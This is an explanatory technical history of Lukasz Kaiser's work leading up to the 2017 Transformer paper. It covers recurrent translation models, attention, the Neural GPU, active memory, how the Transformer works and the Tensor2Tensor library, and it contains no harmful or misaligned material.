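# Lukasz Kaiser and the 2017 Transformer paper, "Attention Is All You Need"

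## Machine translation before 2017 and Kaiser's earlier models

Lukasz Kaiser, a deep-learning researcher who worked at Google Brain and later at OpenAI, wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) with Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer and five others. According to a footnote in the paper, Kaiser and Aidan Gomez designed parts of the software library Tensor2Tensor and implemented it, replacing the team's earlier code and "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research".

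"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. It was first used for machine translation, where the standard networks then processed a sentence one word at a time. Kaiser had worked with such networks since 2014. In 2015 and 2016, he and his co-authors built two models that processed all the words of a sentence in parallel. The second was an explicit attempt to do without attention.

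### Recurrent networks and the fixed-size state

Neural translation models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. In 2014 most tokens were whole words. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) kept the 160,000 most frequent English words and the 80,000 most frequent French ones, and replaced every other word with a single "unknown" token.

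A recurrent network takes the tokens in order. It carries a state vector of fixed size from step to step, and at each step a learned function f combines the old state with the new token:

h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1})

Here x_t is the vector for token t and h_t is the state after the network has read it. For f, researchers mostly used the LSTM (long short-term memory) or the simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both contain gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state the network keeps at each step.

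Sutskever and colleagues joined two such networks into an encoder-decoder model. The encoder, a four-layer LSTM, read the English sentence and ended in a state of 8,000 numbers. That state, v, became the starting point of a second LSTM, the decoder, which wrote the French. At every step the decoder gave each word in its vocabulary a probability, given v and the French words already written, so that the probability of a whole translation was a product:

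p(y_1, …, y_T | x) = p(y_1 | v) · p(y_2 | v, y_1) · … · p(y_T | v, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

To find a probable translation, a procedure called beam search kept a few promising partial translations and extended each one word at a time until the model produced an end-of-sentence token.

Researchers scored machine translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. If the reference is "the committee approved the new budget on Monday" and the machine writes "the committee approved the budget on Monday", all seven of the machine's words occur in the reference. So do five of its six word pairs, three of its five triples and one of its four runs of four words. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these fractions, about 0.59, and multiplies it by a penalty for being shorter than the reference, here about 0.87. Leaving out one adjective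 therefore lowers the score from 100 to roughly 52. In practice, researchers add up the counts over a whole test set before computing the score.

Small differences in BLEU can come from the scoring script. Sutskever and colleagues noted that the same system's output scored 37.0 with their script and 35.8 on the website of WMT, the annual translation competition that supplied the data. On the WMT 2014 English-to-French test, their own five networks working together scored 34.8, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system, the older statistical kind that assembled translations from a table of phrase pairs. A single network scored 25.9 with the English words in normal order and 30.6 with them reversed, which put the beginning of the source sentence close to the beginning of the translation.

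### Attention as a remedy for the bottleneck

The encoder had to represent every sentence, whether five words long or fifty, with the same number of values. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this limited translation quality, especially on long sentences. Their model kept a vector h_j for each position j in the source sentence. Two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and one backwards, produced these vectors, so each vector described a word and the words on both sides of it.

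The decoder then consulted all of the vectors afresh for every word it wrote. Before writing word i, a small network compared the decoder's current state with each h_j and returned a score e_ij for how well the two matched. A softmax function turned the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the decoder received the weighted average:

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

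For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a three-word sentence give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weighted average is called attention. Because the weights vary smoothly, ordinary gradient training can adjust them together with the rest of the network, and nobody has to label which French word corresponds to which English one. Bahdanau and colleagues showed the benefit with "the man", which becomes "l'homme". The French article depends on the noun, and the model put weight on both English words when it produced the article.

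With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised BLEU from 17.82 to 26.75 on English to French. The version with attention showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more, where the version without it declined steeply. Even after longer training, the attention model scored 28.45 on the full test set, below the phrase-based system's 33.30. On sentences without unknown words, the attention model was slightly ahead, 36.15 to 35.63. The evidence on long sentences was a little mixed, because Sutskever and colleagues had found no trouble with them using a model without attention that had a much larger state and reversed input.

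Translation models with attention were still recurrent, which limited their speed. A graphics processor (GPU) is fast because it carries out thousands of multiplications at once. But a recurrent network needs h_49 to compute h_50, and so on back through the sentence, so fifty tokens take fifty sequential steps on any hardware. Engineers could use more of the GPU's capacity by processing many sentences together, but Vaswani and colleagues later pointed out that memory limits how many can be batched when the sequences are long.

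Sutskever and colleagues had this problem. Their model processed about 1,700 words a second on one GPU, which they judged too slow. They spread its layers over eight GPUs and reached 6,300 words a second, less than four times the speed, and training still took about ten days. Kaiser (2025), in *Learning Powerful Models*, a talk at OpenAI, named the same two weaknesses of recurrent networks. These networks use a constant amount of space however long the text is, and their state has to change at every word, which makes parallel computation difficult.

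### From automata theory to parsing

Kaiser came to the field from mathematical logic. After a master's degree in Wroclaw, he earned his doctorate at RWTH Aachen University with the thesis *Logic and games on automatic structures* (Kaiser, 2008), which shared the 2009 Beth Prize for dissertations, according to FoLLI's *Past winners of the Beth Prize*. Automatic structures are mathematical structures whose relations can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. In the games, one player tries to show that a formula is true and the other that it is false. Kaiser moved to the Paris laboratory LIAFA in 2010, held a tenured post at Université Paris Diderot, and by his own account joined Google towards the end of 2013.

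A year later came *Grammar as a Foreign Language* (2014), by Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues, which marks its first two authors as equal contributors. The task was constituency parsing: given a sentence, produce the tree that groups its words into noun phrases, verb phrases and so on. Existing parsers had the idea of a tree built deep into their algorithms. Vinyals and colleagues wrote the tree out as a string of brackets instead, and treated that string as the translation of the sentence. "John sleeps" becomes something like

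(S (NP XX )NP (VP XX )VP )S

where S stands for sentence, NP and VP for noun and verb phrase, and XX for a word. An LSTM with attention, three layers deep and with 256 units in each, then learned to "translate" English into this language of 128 symbols.

Parsing researchers measure success by F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. On the standard dataset, a small set of 40,000 hand-annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the model without attention scored below 70. With attention it scored 88.3, and five such models together scored 90.5, about level with the 90.4 of the BerkeleyParser, a specialised system.

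More data also helped. The team ran two existing parsers over news text from the web and kept about 11 million sentences for which both produced the same parse. A single attention model trained on these and the hand-annotated sentences scored 92.5, a new record, and an ensemble scored 92.8. The network had in effect learned from the output of specialised parsers that it then outperformed, and it had used more data than the earlier record-holders. Although the network contained no rules about trees, only 0.8 per cent of its outputs on the development set had mismatched brackets.

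### The Neural GPU

Kaiser's next model was for a task on which attention did badly. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) wanted a network that could learn a procedure such as long multiplication from examples alone, then apply it to numbers far longer than any in training. Their reasoning draws on automata, Kaiser's old subject. A finite automaton can check the addition of two numbers if their digits arrive in aligned pairs, but no finite automaton can do the same for multiplication. They take the multiplication result from a paper co-written by Erich Grädel, whose group in Aachen Kaiser had belonged to.

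The Neural GPU has no reading head that moves along the input. It writes the entire input of n symbols into a grid of 4 by n cells, each holding 24 numbers, and then updates every cell at the same time. The update is a convolution: each cell's new value depends on the block of three by three cells around it, with the same learned weights everywhere. Gates like those of a GRU decide how much of the old value s to keep:

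s′ = u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U ∗ (r ⊙ s) + B)

The star stands for convolution and ⊙ for cell-by-cell multiplication. U and B are learned weights, and u and r are gates that the network computes from s by further convolutions. The network applies two such layers n times, then produces all the output symbols at once. Kaiser and Sutskever compared the design to a cellular automaton, a grid of simple cells that all update at the same time based on their neighbours, because such automata can multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n.

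They trained the Neural GPU on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. It made no errors in addition or multiplication at any length they tried. An LSTM with attention had about 200,000 parameters, compared with the Neural GPU's 30,000, but got 73 per cent of additions right at 25 bits and none at 100. The LSTM could not learn multiplication even at 20 bits.

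These figures come from the best of the 729 models that Kaiser and Sutskever trained for each result, using different settings and random starting points. Usually only a few of the 729 worked without error at 2,000 bits. Multiplication also depended on starting the network with several sets of weights for successive steps and gradually forcing them to become one during training. Decimal multiplication failed altogether. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) removed much of this fragility. Their version learned binary multiplication in 800 training steps instead of the original's 30,000, and it also learned decimal multiplication.

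### Active memory against attention

*Can Active Memory Replace Attention?* (2016), by Kaiser and Samy Bengio of Google Brain (not Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2014 attention paper), applied the Neural GPU to English-French translation, where, unlike in arithmetic, an input can have more than one right answer. Kaiser and Bengio used the term "active memory" for any model that, like the Neural GPU, changes its whole memory at every step. An attention model instead reads part of its memory and leaves the memory unchanged.

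Their case against attention was that the softmax tends to concentrate on a single position. To add 1250 and 2315, a model has to look at a digit of each number at once, which a single attention mechanism does poorly and two could manage. (The Transformer does run several attention mechanisms in parallel, an idea its footnote credits to Noam Shazeer.)

The plain Neural GPU failed at translation, and Kaiser and Bengio traced the failure to its choosing each output word independently of the others. "Thank you" can be translated into French as "merci" or "je vous remercie", but a model that fills each slot separately can produce "merci vous remercie". They tried a "Markovian" version, in which each word depended on the one before it, and the Extended Neural GPU, which added a decoder with an output tape. The tape was a second grid that collected all the words written so far and fed into every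 further update.

| Model | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Neural GPU | 30.1 | below 5 |
| Markovian Neural GPU | 11.8 | below 5 |
| Extended Neural GPU | 3.3 | 29.6 |
| GRU with attention | 3.4 | 26.4 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of the correct translation; a value of 30 is as bad as guessing among 30 equally likely words. Kaiser and Bengio concluded that active memory had fallen short because it lacked the dependence on all earlier output, and that with this dependence it could match attention. The Extended Neural GPU also lost less quality on long sentences, the problem attention was introduced to solve.

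The Extended Neural GPU roughly matched the attention model, despite its three-point lead in BLEU, because the two models used different search procedures. For the Extended Neural GPU, Kaiser and Bengio tried every output length from the length of the input to twice that and kept the most probable translation, while the attention model used a wider beam search with corrections for length and coverage. The two models had almost equal perplexity, which does not depend on the search. The attention baseline was also modest, chosen to be similar in size (about 120 million parameters against 110 million), and Kaiser and Bengio reported that larger attention models had done better on the same test. On parsing with the 40,000 hand-annotated sentences, the Extended Neural GPU scored 85.1, behind the 88.3 of the 2014 attention model, though Kaiser and Bengio had done no special tuning.

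The parallel design also did not make the model faster yet. A training step took about 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the attention model. Convolution updated all positions of the sentence together, but the updates had to run one after another, and their number grew with the length of the sentence.

Kaiser and Bengio thought that active memory might well replace soft attention, which averages over items, since they knew of no task on which soft attention was clearly better. They also expected some tasks to need a mechanism that picks out single items, and looked forward to models that combined it with active memory. In the background section of the 2017 Transformer paper, Vaswani and colleagues listed the Extended Neural GPU first among earlier attempts to reduce sequential computation, along with two other convolutional models, ByteNet and ConvS2S. They objected that convolutional networks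 need more operations to connect two words the further apart the words are.

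## How the Transformer works and what the paper reported

The Transformer uses self-attention to connect any two words of a sentence directly, however far apart they are. Bahdanau and colleagues had used weighted averaging between a decoder and a source sentence, and self-attention applies it among the words of one sentence. In *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, Uszkoreit (2017) illustrated the benefit with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A reader can't tell that "bank" means a riverbank until the last word. A recurrent network has to retain information about "bank" while it processes every word in between, whereas a Transformer can combine "bank" and "river" in one step.

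### Embedding and position

The encoder first looks up a learned vector of 512 numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The example sentence has nine tokens if all its words are in the vocabulary.

The model then needs a signal for word order. A weighted average comes out the same whatever order its items are in, so self-attention alone would give "dog" the same vector in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a second vector of 512 numbers to each embedding, made of sines and cosines of the token's position:

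PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

"Bank" is at position 4, counting from zero. Its signal begins with sin 4 and cos 4, about −0.76 and −0.65, while the signal for "after", at position 5, begins with −0.96 and 0.28. Each later sine-cosine pair changes more slowly than the one before it, and the last takes about 60,000 positions to complete a cycle.

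Moving k places along the sentence rotates each sine-cosine pair by a fixed angle, wherever the move starts. Vaswani and colleagues hoped this would help the model learn relative positions, such as "two words back". Position vectors learned in training worked about equally well, scoring 25.7 BLEU against 25.8 for the sines and cosines. The team kept the sines and cosines because the formula might also work for sentences longer than any in training.

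### Self-attention in numbers

A self-attention layer multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the word a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every word in the sentence, including "bank" itself: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A softmax turns these scores into weights, and the output for "bank" is the weighted average of all the values. With the queries, keys and values of the whole sentence stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

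Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the number of entries in a key.

For a small example using only three of the words, suppose the query of "bank" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys of "river", "crossing" and "the" are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values were the single numbers 10, 5 and 0, the output would be about 7.9.

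Without the division, the weights would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The problem gets worse with longer keys. If the entries of queries and keys behave like independent random numbers with variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. The Transformer's keys have 64 entries, so raw scores of 8 or −8 would be common, and the softmax would often put almost all the weight on one word. Small changes in the scores would then hardly change the weights, leaving very little gradient for training. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why plain dot products had done worse than Bahdanau's small scoring network when keys were long. Dot products are much faster in practice, because a GPU can compute all of a sentence's scores as one matrix multiplication.

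### Why eight heads

A single attention operation gives each word one weighted average, which blends information from different places. Kaiser and Bengio had raised a similar objection in 2016. To address this, the Transformer runs eight attention operations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own matrices and uses queries, keys and values of 64 numbers, an eighth of the full width of 512. The layer joins the eight outputs into a vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by one more learned matrix. Because the heads are narrow, all eight together take about as much computation as one full-width head.

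Uszkoreit illustrated what a head can learn with two sentences, one in which "it" referred to an animal and one in which "it" referred to a street. The two nouns have different genders in French, so the correct translation of "it" depends on which noun it refers to. The Transformer translated both sentences correctly, unlike Google Translate at the time. In one of the encoder's eight heads, the weights from "it" to the two nouns shifted according to which noun "it" referred to.

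The model scored 24.9 BLEU on English-to-German development data with a single full-width attention head, 0.9 points lower than with eight heads. Sixteen heads did as well as eight, and 32 did slightly worse, at 25.4.

Later work made the reason for this gain less clear. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, took a trained English-to-French Transformer with 16 heads per layer and switched off its encoder's 96 self-attention heads one at a time. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and half of those improved it. Most layers still worked with a single head. Some needed several, especially the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by more than 13 BLEU points. But all the heads had been present during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could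 have learned as well without them.

Liu and Liu (2021), in *Multi-head or Single-head?*, argued that single-head attention can also combine several positions if the network has more layers, because it can do so one layer after another. They compared a network of 24 layers and 16 heads per layer with one of 384 single-head layers, which has the same total number of heads and is roughly the same size. The deeper network was hard to train, but they stabilized it with newer techniques and found that much deeper single-head networks performed better. On their account, the main advantage of multiple heads is that they keep the network shallow enough to train reliably.

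### The rest of the encoder

After self-attention, each word's vector goes through a feed-forward network on its own:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The first matrix expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, the maximum sets negative numbers to zero, and the second matrix reduces the vector back to 512. Each layer has its own matrices, which it applies at every position. These networks hold more of the model's parameters than attention does. Each encoder layer has about 2.1 million parameters in its network and 1 million in attention.

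Both parts of the layer also have a residual connection, which adds the input x back to the output, followed by normalization, which rescales the numbers in each vector to a standard range:

LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

Because of the residual connection, attention only has to compute a change to the vector for "bank", such as a shift towards the riverbank sense, and the rest of the vector stays the same. The encoder has six of these layers, each with its own parameters.

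### The decoder and its mask

The decoder also has six layers. When it is producing "Je suis arrivé", each layer first applies self-attention to the French words so far. A second attention step then takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output, so every French position can draw on every English one. A feed-forward network follows. After the last layer, the model scores each token in the vocabulary by comparing its embedding with the resulting vector, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

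In training, the correct translation is known, so the decoder can predict all of its words at once. It receives the translation shifted one place to the right. For each position, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. If three French positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the third is masked, the weights become about 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The prediction of "arrivé" can therefore depend on "Je suis" and on the English sentence, but not on "arrivé" itself.

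When the trained model translates a new sentence, it has no correct translation to use as input. The decoder has to produce each token before it can use that token to predict the next, so generation is still sequential. Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential as one of their research goals.

### What self-attention costs

For a sequence of n tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers, comparing all pairs of tokens takes on the order of n²d operations, and a recurrent layer takes on the order of nd². The table gives both counts for d = 512, along with the count for a convolutional layer that combines k = 3 neighbouring positions. "Longest path" is the number of steps needed to connect the two most distant tokens.

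| Layer | Operations | 50 tokens | 50,000 tokens | Sequential steps | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n²d | 1.3 million | 1.3 trillion | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | nd² | 13 million | 13 billion | n | n |
| Convolutional | knd² | 39 million | 39 billion | constant | log n at best |

Self-attention takes fewer operations than a recurrent layer when the text has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers, which was true of nearly all sentences in translation. It needs about a tenth as many operations for a text of 50 tokens, but about a hundred times as many for one of 50,000.

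The actual saving on short sentences is somewhat less than tenfold, because the formulas leave out constant factors and the work of computing the queries, keys and values, which itself grows with nd². The number of sequential steps matters more for speed. In a recurrent layer, that number grows with the length of the sentence, as did the Extended Neural GPU's rounds of updates. The Transformer's encoder has six layers regardless of sentence length, and each processes all positions at once.

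Vaswani and colleagues expected the short paths to make relations between distant words easier to learn. Tang, Müller and colleagues tested this in *Why Self-Attention?* (2018) with German verbs, which have to agree with their subjects. They trained recurrent, convolutional and Transformer models with the same software, and added a stronger recurrent model trained with a different toolkit. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to a correct German sentence than to a copy with the verb in the wrong number. When more than ten words separated subject and verb, the Transformer was right 97.1 per cent of the time and the stronger recurrent model 96.3 per cent. At distances of 13 words or more, the stronger recurrent model did as well as the Transformer or better. The convolutional model was right only 84.9 per cent of the time when more than ten words intervened, although its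 paths were shorter than those of the recurrent models.

Short paths therefore do not seem to explain much of the Transformer's lead. Tang and colleagues found that it had a clearer advantage in translating words with several meanings, such as German "Schlange", which can mean "snake" or "queue". Uszkoreit's example, "bank", is another such word.

Self-attention needs a lot of memory and computation for long texts. In measurements reported in *Transformers are RNNs* (2020), ordinary attention could handle at most 4,096 positions on a GPU with 11 gigabytes of memory. In *Reformer* (2020), Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya noted that a single sequence of 64,000 tokens could exhaust the memory of an accelerator, the type of chip used for training. For a sequence that long, each head would have to compute about four billion scores. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested limiting attention to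 a neighbourhood of r positions, which would reduce the computation to rnd but lengthen the longest path to about n/r steps.

### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues trained on the WMT 2014 data, which had about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. They split the text into word pieces, with a vocabulary of about 37,000 for the German task and 32,000 for the French. They trained all the models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base model had 65 million parameters and trained in 12 hours. The big model, which used vectors of 1,024 numbers and 16 attention heads, had 213 million parameters and trained in three and a half days.

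"Attention Is All You Need" compares the Transformer mainly with GNMT, Google's recurrent translation system; ConvS2S, a convolutional model; and MoE, a model by Shazeer and others that uses only part of its network for each input. Some of the scores come from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several trained models.

| System | German BLEU | Training operations | French BLEU | Training operations |
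|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.0 or 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

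For English-to-German translation, the base model beat every earlier system, including ensembles, with about a third of the training compute of ConvS2S, which had used the least. The big model scored another 1.1 BLEU points higher, but used as much compute as a single GNMT model and more than twice as much as ConvS2S. For English-to-French, the big model used less than a fifth as much compute as MoE, the best earlier single model. The base model used even less, but its score of 38.1 was below those of all the earlier systems in the table.

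The operation counts are estimates. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and by the speed they assumed each GPU could sustain, which for the P100 was 9.5 trillion operations a second (9.5 TFLOPS). For the base model:

12 hours × 3,600 seconds × 8 GPUs × 9.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸

This measures hardware time more than arithmetic, since a GPU that is idle half the time counts the same as one that is always busy. The method therefore favors the Transformer, which was designed partly to use GPUs well.

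### Which parts mattered

To see which parts of the design mattered, Vaswani and colleagues changed one aspect of the base model at a time and measured BLEU on the English-to-German development set. These scores are lower than the test scores above.

| Change to the base model | BLEU | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 65 |
| One head | 24.9 | 65 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 | 58 |
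| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 | 36 |
| Eight layers | 25.5 | 80 |
| Vectors of 256 numbers | 24.5 | 28 |
| Vectors of 1,024 numbers | 26.0 | 168 |
| Feed-forward layer of 4,096 numbers | 26.2 | 90 |
| No dropout | 24.6 | 65 |

Model size had the largest effect. Cutting the model to two layers lowered the score by 2.1 points, more than twice the loss from using one head. Removing dropout, which randomly sets some numbers to zero during training, lowered it by 1.2 points, also more than using one head did. The loss from shorter keys suggested to the team that matching queries to keys is hard, and that a more sophisticated method than a dot product might work better.

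The table has one score per setting and no margin of error, so it is hard to draw conclusions from differences of 0.2 or 0.3. For example, eight layers scored lower than six on BLEU but slightly better on perplexity. The team also did not train a recurrent network in the same way, which would have separated the effect of attention from that of the training. Tang and colleagues came closer to such a test a year later, using the same software and, as far as possible, the same settings. Their Transformer scored 26.7 on the 2014 German test, and their recurrent model scored 23.3. A stronger recurrent model, trained with different software and settings, scored 24.7.

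The team also tried replacing the feed-forward networks with attention over learned keys and values, an experiment described in an appendix to a version of the paper on the preprint server arXiv. Two variants scored 25.5 and 25.9, about the same as the base model, but took 16 hours to train instead of 12.

### Differences between versions

The paper's headline scores depend on the version. The abstract on the conference website gives 27.5 BLEU for German and 41.1 for French, from a model with 165 million parameters. The conference paper gives 28.4 and 41.0, and its big model has 213 million parameters. A later arXiv version raises the French score to 41.8 in the abstract and results table but leaves it at 41.0 in the discussion of the results.

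For German, even the lower figure of 27.5 is more than a point above the best earlier ensemble. For French, all three figures beat the best earlier single model, which scored 40.56. The GNMT and ConvS2S ensembles scored 41.16 and 41.29, slightly above 41.0 but below 41.8. The conference paper accordingly claimed a French record only for single models. The later text kept that wording and added an experiment on parsing, which Kaiser had worked on in 2014.

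## Tensor2Tensor and Kaiser's share in the work

Vaswani and colleagues describe each author's contribution in a footnote on the first page of their paper. They say that all eight contributed equally and that their names are in random order, so Kaiser's place as seventh author does not indicate how much he did.

| Author | Contribution according to the footnote |
|---|---|
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started testing the idea |
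| Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin | Designed and implemented the first Transformer models |
| Noam Shazeer | Proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the position signal |
| Niki Parmar | Designed, tuned and evaluated many variants, in the old code and in Tensor2Tensor |
| Llion Jones | Tried new variants; responsible for the initial code, efficient inference and visualizations |
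| Lukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez | Designed parts of Tensor2Tensor and implemented it |

The footnote therefore credits Kaiser with software and his co-authors with the attention mechanism. It also says that Tensor2Tensor (T2T) greatly improved results and made research much faster, but the paper gives no figures for either, such as a BLEU score from the old code. In August 2017, Uszkoreit wrote that the team's ongoing experiments were "accelerated immensely" by T2T, but he gave no measurement either.

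Kaiser and Gomez built T2T as part of a larger team. Kaiser (2017) announced its release on June 19 in *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library* and thanked a core team of 13, including every author of the Transformer paper except Polosukhin. The same 13 people later described the library in a paper, with Kaiser and Ryan Sepassi as corresponding authors.

### Why Kaiser started the library

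In a talk from about 2018, Kaiser recalled that the idea came from his work on GNMT. Training that system took about a week on 64 to 128 GPUs, and the team had tuned everything for that hardware. The GPUs worked asynchronously, each sending its updates without waiting for the others, so some updates were out of date when they arrived. The delays acted as a kind of regularization, so the team reduced dropout.

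Google published the settings, but they didn't carry over to other machines. According to Kaiser, nobody outside the company got the same result with the same network. For the next model, he wanted a library that would work inside and outside Google and give known results on one GPU or many.

This is Kaiser's own account, given after T2T had become a success. He also said that the library "started with the model called Transformer". The team had already built Transformers in Jones's code, but his statement fits the footnote if he meant that the Transformer was the first model in the library.

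### An experiment in T2T

*Tensor2Tensor for Neural Machine Translation* (Vaswani, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) shows how to train an English-to-German Transformer by specifying three names. The problem is "translate_ende_wmt32k", the model is "transformer", and the hyperparameter set is "transformer_base". Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose, such as the number of layers, while training determines the network's parameters.

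The first command downloads the sentence pairs, builds a vocabulary of about 32,000 word pieces and stores each sentence as a list of token numbers. A second command trains the model, and a third uses it to translate a file.

The model has a bottom, a body and a top. For "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", the bottom turns nine token numbers into an array of 9 by 512 numbers. It does the same for the German translation. The body contains the attention and feed-forward layers, and returns one vector for each German position. The top turns each of these vectors into 32,000 scores, and the library compares the resulting probabilities with the correct translation. The library is named after tensors, the term for arrays like these.

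A researcher using Tensor2Tensor can test whether convolutions do better than self-attention by writing a new model body that takes in and returns arrays of the same shape, and naming it in the training command. The data, vocabulary, loss and scoring stay the same. In his release post, Kaiser presented this as the library's main convenience and said that even an LSTM translation model took only a few dozen lines.

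A comparison made this way can still be unfair, because hyperparameters that suit self-attention may not suit convolutions. Kaiser said in the later talk that batch size and learning rate have to be tuned together. But with T2T, other researchers can at least see which settings each model used.

The developers also retrained important models regularly to check that they still reached the expected quality. Kaiser said these tests had exposed at least three bugs in two recent versions of TensorFlow, the Google machine-learning framework that T2T runs on. With such a bug, a model might train normally but end up 2 per cent worse. The developers also kept the random starting points the same from run to run, though they considered it effectively impossible to repeat a run exactly on parallel hardware.

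### The training recipe

T2T came with a training recipe, meaning the choices besides architecture that affect a result. One was how to group sentences into batches. A GPU processes rectangular arrays, so a 10-token sentence in the same batch as a 50-token one needs 40 tokens of padding. Vaswani and colleagues grouped sentence pairs of similar length, with about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens in each batch. That is about 1,000 pairs of 25-token sentences, or 500 pairs of 50-token sentences.

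The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, followed a schedule. For the base model, it was

lrate = 512^(−0.5) · min(step^(−0.5), step · 4000^(−1.5))

During the first 4,000 steps, called the warm-up, the second term is smaller and the rate rises linearly, reaching about 0.00017 at step 1,000 and peaking at about 0.0007 at step 4,000. It then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the step number, to half the peak at step 16,000 and about 0.00014 at step 100,000, where training ended. The warm-up keeps updates small while the parameters are still close to their random starting values.

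Label smoothing trained the model to give the correct token a probability of about 0.9 rather than 1, and to spread the rest over the vocabulary. This made the model less certain and worsened its perplexity on the development set from 4.67 to 4.92, but it raised BLEU from 25.3 to 25.8. That gain is more than half of what the model lost when it used one attention head instead of eight.

For the final scores, the team also averaged checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. The base model was the average of the last five, saved ten minutes apart, and the big model was the average of the last 20. Averaging evens out some of the random variation between training steps. The paper doesn't show how much averaging helped, because the team left it out of the development-set experiments.

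### SliceNet and MultiModel

T2T also included SliceNet, a convolutional translation model that Kaiser had developed at about the same time. Kaiser, Gomez and Chollet (2017) introduced it in *Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Neural Machine Translation*. SliceNet reduces the number of parameters by splitting each convolution into two steps. An ordinary convolution over k positions, with vectors of c numbers, needs kc² parameters. A separable convolution first combines neighbouring positions for each of the c numbers separately, then combines the numbers at each position, which needs only kc + c² parameters. For 31 positions and vectors of 1,000 numbers, the count falls from 31 million to about 1.03 million, which makes it practical for the network to process many more words at once.

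SliceNet still used attention between the translation and the source sentence. It had the same sine-cosine position signal as the Transformer and a similar dot-product attention. In the SliceNet paper's printed formula, however, the division by the square root of the vector length comes after the softmax, where it can't keep the weights from becoming extreme. The footnote in the Transformer paper credits Shazeer with both the position signal and the scaled attention, so the overlap is not evidence that Kaiser invented them.

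In the release post, Kaiser compared the Transformer with SliceNet, his own convolutional model, on the English-to-German test. SliceNet scored 26.1 BLEU after six days on 32 GPUs, just above the previous best single model. The Transformer scored 28.4 after three days on eight GPUs (three and a half, according to the paper), about a seventh of SliceNet's GPU time. A small Transformer reached 24.9 after one day on a single GPU, slightly above GNMT's 24.6.

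The shared library made these results easier to compare, but the models differed in more than architecture. The best SliceNet had 348 million parameters, compared with 213 million for the big Transformer, and the two were trained with different settings. Kaiser also didn't specify in his post what type of GPU he used for SliceNet.

In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) took the modular design further with MultiModel, a single network trained on eight tasks: four kinds of translation, plus parsing, speech recognition, image classification and image captioning. Small networks converted text, sound and images into a common format for a shared main network, which combined convolutions, attention and mixture-of-experts layers like Shazeer's.

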